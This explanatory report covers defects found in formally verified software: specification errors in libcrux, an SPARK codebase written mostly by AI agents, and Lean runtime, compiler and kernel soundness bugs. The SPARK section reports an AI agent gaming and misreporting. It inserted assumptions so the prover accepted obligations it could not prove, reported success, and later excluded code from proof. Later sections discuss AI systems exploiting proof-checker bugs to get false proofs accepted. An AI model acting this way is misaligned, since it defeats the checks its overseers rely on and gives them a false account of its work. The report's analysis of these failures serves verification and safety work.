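Bhargavan also described the record of HACL*, an older library used in Firefox and Linux. Its developers generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly code from 245,000 lines of verified F*. The library also contains 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years, the developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the connecting code, for example when they ran it on a type of machine the developers had not tested.

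Symbolic Software responded the same day by reporting three errors in libcrux's specifications and proofs, which it describes in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026). CE Labs is a spin-off that Cryspen launched in June (Cryspen, *Announcing CE Labs*, 2026). All three errors concern ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that is designed to resist quantum computers.

ML-KEM shortens some numbers to *d* bits and later expands them again. The standard expands a shortened number *y* to 3329*y*/2^*d*, rounded to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor and then rounding down:

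⌊(3329*y* + 2^(*d*−1)) / 2^*d*⌋.

The specification always added 1664 instead of 2^(*d*−1). Adding 1664 is right for shortening a number, where the divisor is 3329, but not for expanding one. With *d* = 1 and *y* = 0, the specification gives 832 instead of 0. At *d* = 11, the specification and the standard both give 0 for *y* = 0, so Symbolic Software overstates the error when it says that they disagree on every input at all five settings of *d* it lists.

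The second error was in the specification for encryption, which added a polynomial in transformed form to two others in ordinary form without first converting it back. The third was a lemma, a smaller statement used in a larger proof, under which certain 12-bit numbers always fit in one bit. Someone had apparently copied it from the code for 1-bit numbers and forgotten to change the limit.

In the first two cases, the Rust code that users run was correct but its specification was wrong. No valid proof could show that the code matched those specifications, so trying to complete the proofs would have exposed both errors. But Cryspen's build system accepted the relevant proofs without checking them. By default, it also skipped modules marked as slow, including the one with the false lemma. Symbolic Software found no automated process that turned the check back on, although a status page listed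 these modules as fully verified.

Bhargavan had written that every proposed change must pass re-verification of all the code before the developers accept it. If Symbolic Software is right about the build settings, this was not true of the skipped modules. Code with an unchecked proof should count as unproved, whatever its documentation says, and a user could find out whether a module's proof was checked only by reading the build files.

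Later that month, Symbolic Software (2026) reported three more errors in libcrux's code for ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. Two affected the running program, and Cryspen fixed them in March. The third was a wrong description of a multiplication instruction on some processors. The proofs took this description as an axiom, a statement assumed without proof, so the error could affect every proof that used it.

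*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), Symbolic Software's paper on the dispute, counts 13 vulnerabilities. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi found that Amazon's verified cryptographic library had the same types of failure, but that the two projects differed in how clearly they documented their limits and whether they ran their proofs automatically.

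The two sides also disagreed about conduct. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and then adopted them under the chief executive's name. Bhargavan asked reviewers to work constructively with the company and be patient while it investigated. In an advisory for hpke-rs, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-g433-pq76-6cmf* (2026), Cryspen credited Kobeissi as the first to report two of the problems it had fixed. Cryspen's *Security Policy* commits the company to issuing advisories for all libcrux releases that contain bug fixes, starting in February 2026.

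### Defects that survived 49,280 proof obligations

SPARK's proof tool divides a proof into obligations, which are separate statements it must prove. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, the tool proved all 49,280 obligations for about 77,700 lines of code, most of it written by AI agents. For most modules, however, the proofs establish only the absence of run-time errors, such as reading outside an array or using a variable before setting it. Only a few modules, including some standard hashing and encryption functions, are proved to compute the right answer.

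One of the other modules implements FrodoKEM, a key-agreement method with several versions. The agent's code always packed two bits of a message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version. No proof obligation specified the packing's output. The smallest version passed its known-answer tests, which compare a program's outputs with official examples, but the tests for the larger versions revealed the mistake.

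A second mistake was in SSH, a protocol for secure connections between computers. Both ends compute session keys from a shared secret *K*, a record of the exchange *H*, a letter *X* for the type of key, and a session identifier. The standard and the agent's code differed in the order of the middle two:

standard: HASH(*K*, *H*, *X*, session identifier)

agent's code: HASH(*K*, *X*, *H*, session identifier)

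Every proof obligation passed, and the opening handshake, which doesn't use these keys, succeeded. But the first encrypted packet failed when the agent's program connected to OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation. Connecting the program to a copy of itself would not have revealed the fault, because both copies would have computed the same wrong keys.

The agent also tried to get around the proof tool when it couldn't prove some obligations. It inserted commands that made the tool assume they were true, then reported success. A human supervisor noticed, and the agent's instructions now forbid this. The agent later excluded code from proof in many places instead. Banning all exclusions was impractical because some code, such as networking code, has to remain outside SPARK, so people still had to check what the agent had excluded.

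With this approach, supervising the FrodoKEM work took about six hours, while a junior developer needed about six weeks for a comparable program and proof. The comparison covers only one module and one developer, but it fits Kleppmann's prediction that specifications rather than proofs would become the hard part.

### Faults in the runtime and compiler

Fuzzing lean-zip also exposed a bug in Lean's runtime. To store *n* bytes, the runtime allocated 24 + *n* bytes of memory. It calculated this total with 64-bit numbers, which wrap around to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. A request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes therefore allocated only 23 bytes, and the program could then write far more data than would fit. A small ZIP archive with a false size could trigger this through lean-zip's archive module.

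The fault was present in every version of Lean 4 up to that point. It didn't make any theorem about lean-zip false, because the theorems describe the program's functions in logic and assume that the runtime carries them out correctly. It could affect unproved Lean programs in the same way. *Lean 4.29.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) records the fix, released on 14 April, which makes Lean report that it is out of memory instead of allocating too little.

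A later fault did let Lean accept false theorems. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows Lean accepting a very short, invalid proof of the theorem. The team found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. It was in a function that extracts part of a string. Given an extremely large starting position, the function's logical definition returned an empty string, but its compiled code returned the whole original string.

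The false proof evaluated the same expression in both ways. One evaluation gave an empty result, and the other gave a result containing text. Any statement can be proved from this contradiction.

This defect could affect only proofs that use compiled code to settle a step, not those that rely on the kernel alone. Lean's command for this, `native_decide`, adds the compiler to the trusted base. Lean's list of the axioms behind such a theorem includes an extra one for that step. A compiled program could still behave differently from its proved description if it called the function with such a position, even if its proof never used `native_decide`.

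Lean's developers fixed a related memory fault about three hours after Trail of Bits reported it, and fixed the mismatch five days after the report. The correction appeared in Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc1* (2026), a trial release dated 10 August, and reached the stable version on 14 September.

### Faults in Lean's proof checker

A fault in the kernel is harder to detect because the false theorem may show no unusual axioms. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1. The kernel accepted the disproof even though it was invalid. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug.

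A bug in Lean's kernel let an attacker prove any statement, including false ones. The kernel checks each new data type that a user defines, and for some nested definitions it first creates a simpler version. If the data didn't use one of the definition's parameters, the kernel left that parameter out of the simpler version and didn't check it, so an attacker could put an invalid expression there. Lean's ordinary front end catches such expressions, so the attacker had to write a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel.

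The Lean team described the bug as a coding mistake, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory, in an account quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The team produced a fix within an hour of the report. On 2 August, Brossard's *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026) publicised the problem with a proof that 0 = 1 and advised users to recheck security-critical proofs on a corrected kernel. Brossard wrote that no stable release yet contained the fix, but Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), which records the fix, is dated 28 July.

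Independent checkers can catch such faults by checking the same proof with different code. nanoda, a separate Lean kernel written in Rust, did check the parameter that the official kernel missed. The false Collatz proof still passed a week-old version of nanoda because it also exploited an unrelated bug in that version, which nanoda's developers had already fixed in the current one. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its developers had copied the design of that part.

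Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove a contradiction. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) explains the faults behind them:

- **Equality checks.** The kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal can miss some equalities. It might confirm that *a* equals *b* and *b* equals *c*, but fail to confirm directly that *a* equals *c*. By storing confirmed results in groups, the kernel made its answer depend on which questions came first, and a crafted input exploited the inconsistency.
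- **Classification of expressions.** When the kernel couldn't tell whether an expression was a logical statement, it answered that it wasn't. It should have rejected the expression, and answering "no" let an attacker skip a later check.
- **Memory counts.** The runtime counts how many times a program refers to each object in memory. On a computer with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could push a 32-bit count past its limit and make the kernel use memory that the runtime had already released.

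The table shows how the two independent checkers would have dealt with these faults and the one behind the Collatz proof.

| Fault in the official system | First stable release with the fix | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter | 4.32.2, 28 July | Current version unaffected | Affected |
| Equality checks | 4.33.1, 21 August | Caught both known exploits | Not reported |
| Classification of expressions | 4.33.1, 21 August | Accepted the false proof | Believed unaffected |
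| Memory counts | 4.33.1, 21 August | Unaffected | Not reported |

A second checker would therefore have stopped most of these attacks, and at least one of the two was apparently safe from each fault. But their failures are not independent. Both nanoda and the official kernel accepted the false proof based on classification, much as separately written programs failed together in Knight and Leveson's experiment. An attacker can also design one proof to exploit different bugs in several checkers, as happened with the Collatz proof.

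How much this matters depends on who wrote the proof. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) states that all three of Selsam's attacks need deliberately constructed input, so developers who check only their own ordinary code have little reason to worry. Someone who accepts proofs from strangers, or from an AI system trained to get proofs accepted, has more reason to worry. Brossard quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, as saying that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to use proofs from an untrusted AI depends on a checker that such an AI can't fool.

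Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs that may be dishonest. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an earlier kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol did not affect comparator, because exploiting the bug required running a program in the same process as the kernel. The fault behind the Collatz proof did affect comparator, so users who need to guard against dishonest proofs should also run an up-to-date independent checker.

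### Why the cases give no defect rate

None of these reports describes proved code that gave a wrong answer in ordinary use on an input covered by a completed, valid proof. This is partly a matter of logic, because such code can't fail if everything the proof assumes is true. It is more useful to know that the assumptions about Lean's runtime and kernel were hard to break. Attackers needed an impossible file size, an absurd position in a string, or a definition built for the purpose. The known faults in specifications and unproved code were often much easier to reach. Anyone using the agent's SSH program with OpenSSH would have hit the swapped keys in the first encrypted packet.

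Tests caught that fault because they ran the whole program against something its author had not written. Tests of the compiled program also exercise the compiler and runtime, whose correctness is only assumed in the proof. Engineers can also test a specification if it is runnable, as Microsoft's do for SymCrypt. Testing libcrux's specification on the number 0 would have revealed the wrong rounding constant. But tests can still miss faults in cases they don't cover, and an official set of examples that covered only the smallest version of FrodoKEM would have missed the packing error.

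These cases can't show how common any type of defect is, because researchers publish the attacks that find something and nobody knows how many unsuccessful ones went unreported. Kobeissi's paper counts nine faults in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs, but it doesn't adjust for the amount of each or how hard the auditors looked, so the count doesn't show that unverified code is about twice as faulty. The rapid series of kernel bugs in the summer of 2026 may reflect better tools for finding them. Lean's developers fixed at least five between 22 July and 21 August, but most of them could have been there for years.

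A fair estimate of how much proof helps would require comparing proved and unproved programs that do the same job, with equal effort spent attacking each. The Csmith study came close to this. Yang and colleagues ran the same test generator on CompCert and on conventional compilers, and found bugs in the conventional compilers' optimisation stages but none in CompCert's. This is good evidence that proof helped in one compiler, but it doesn't give a defect rate for proved software in general.
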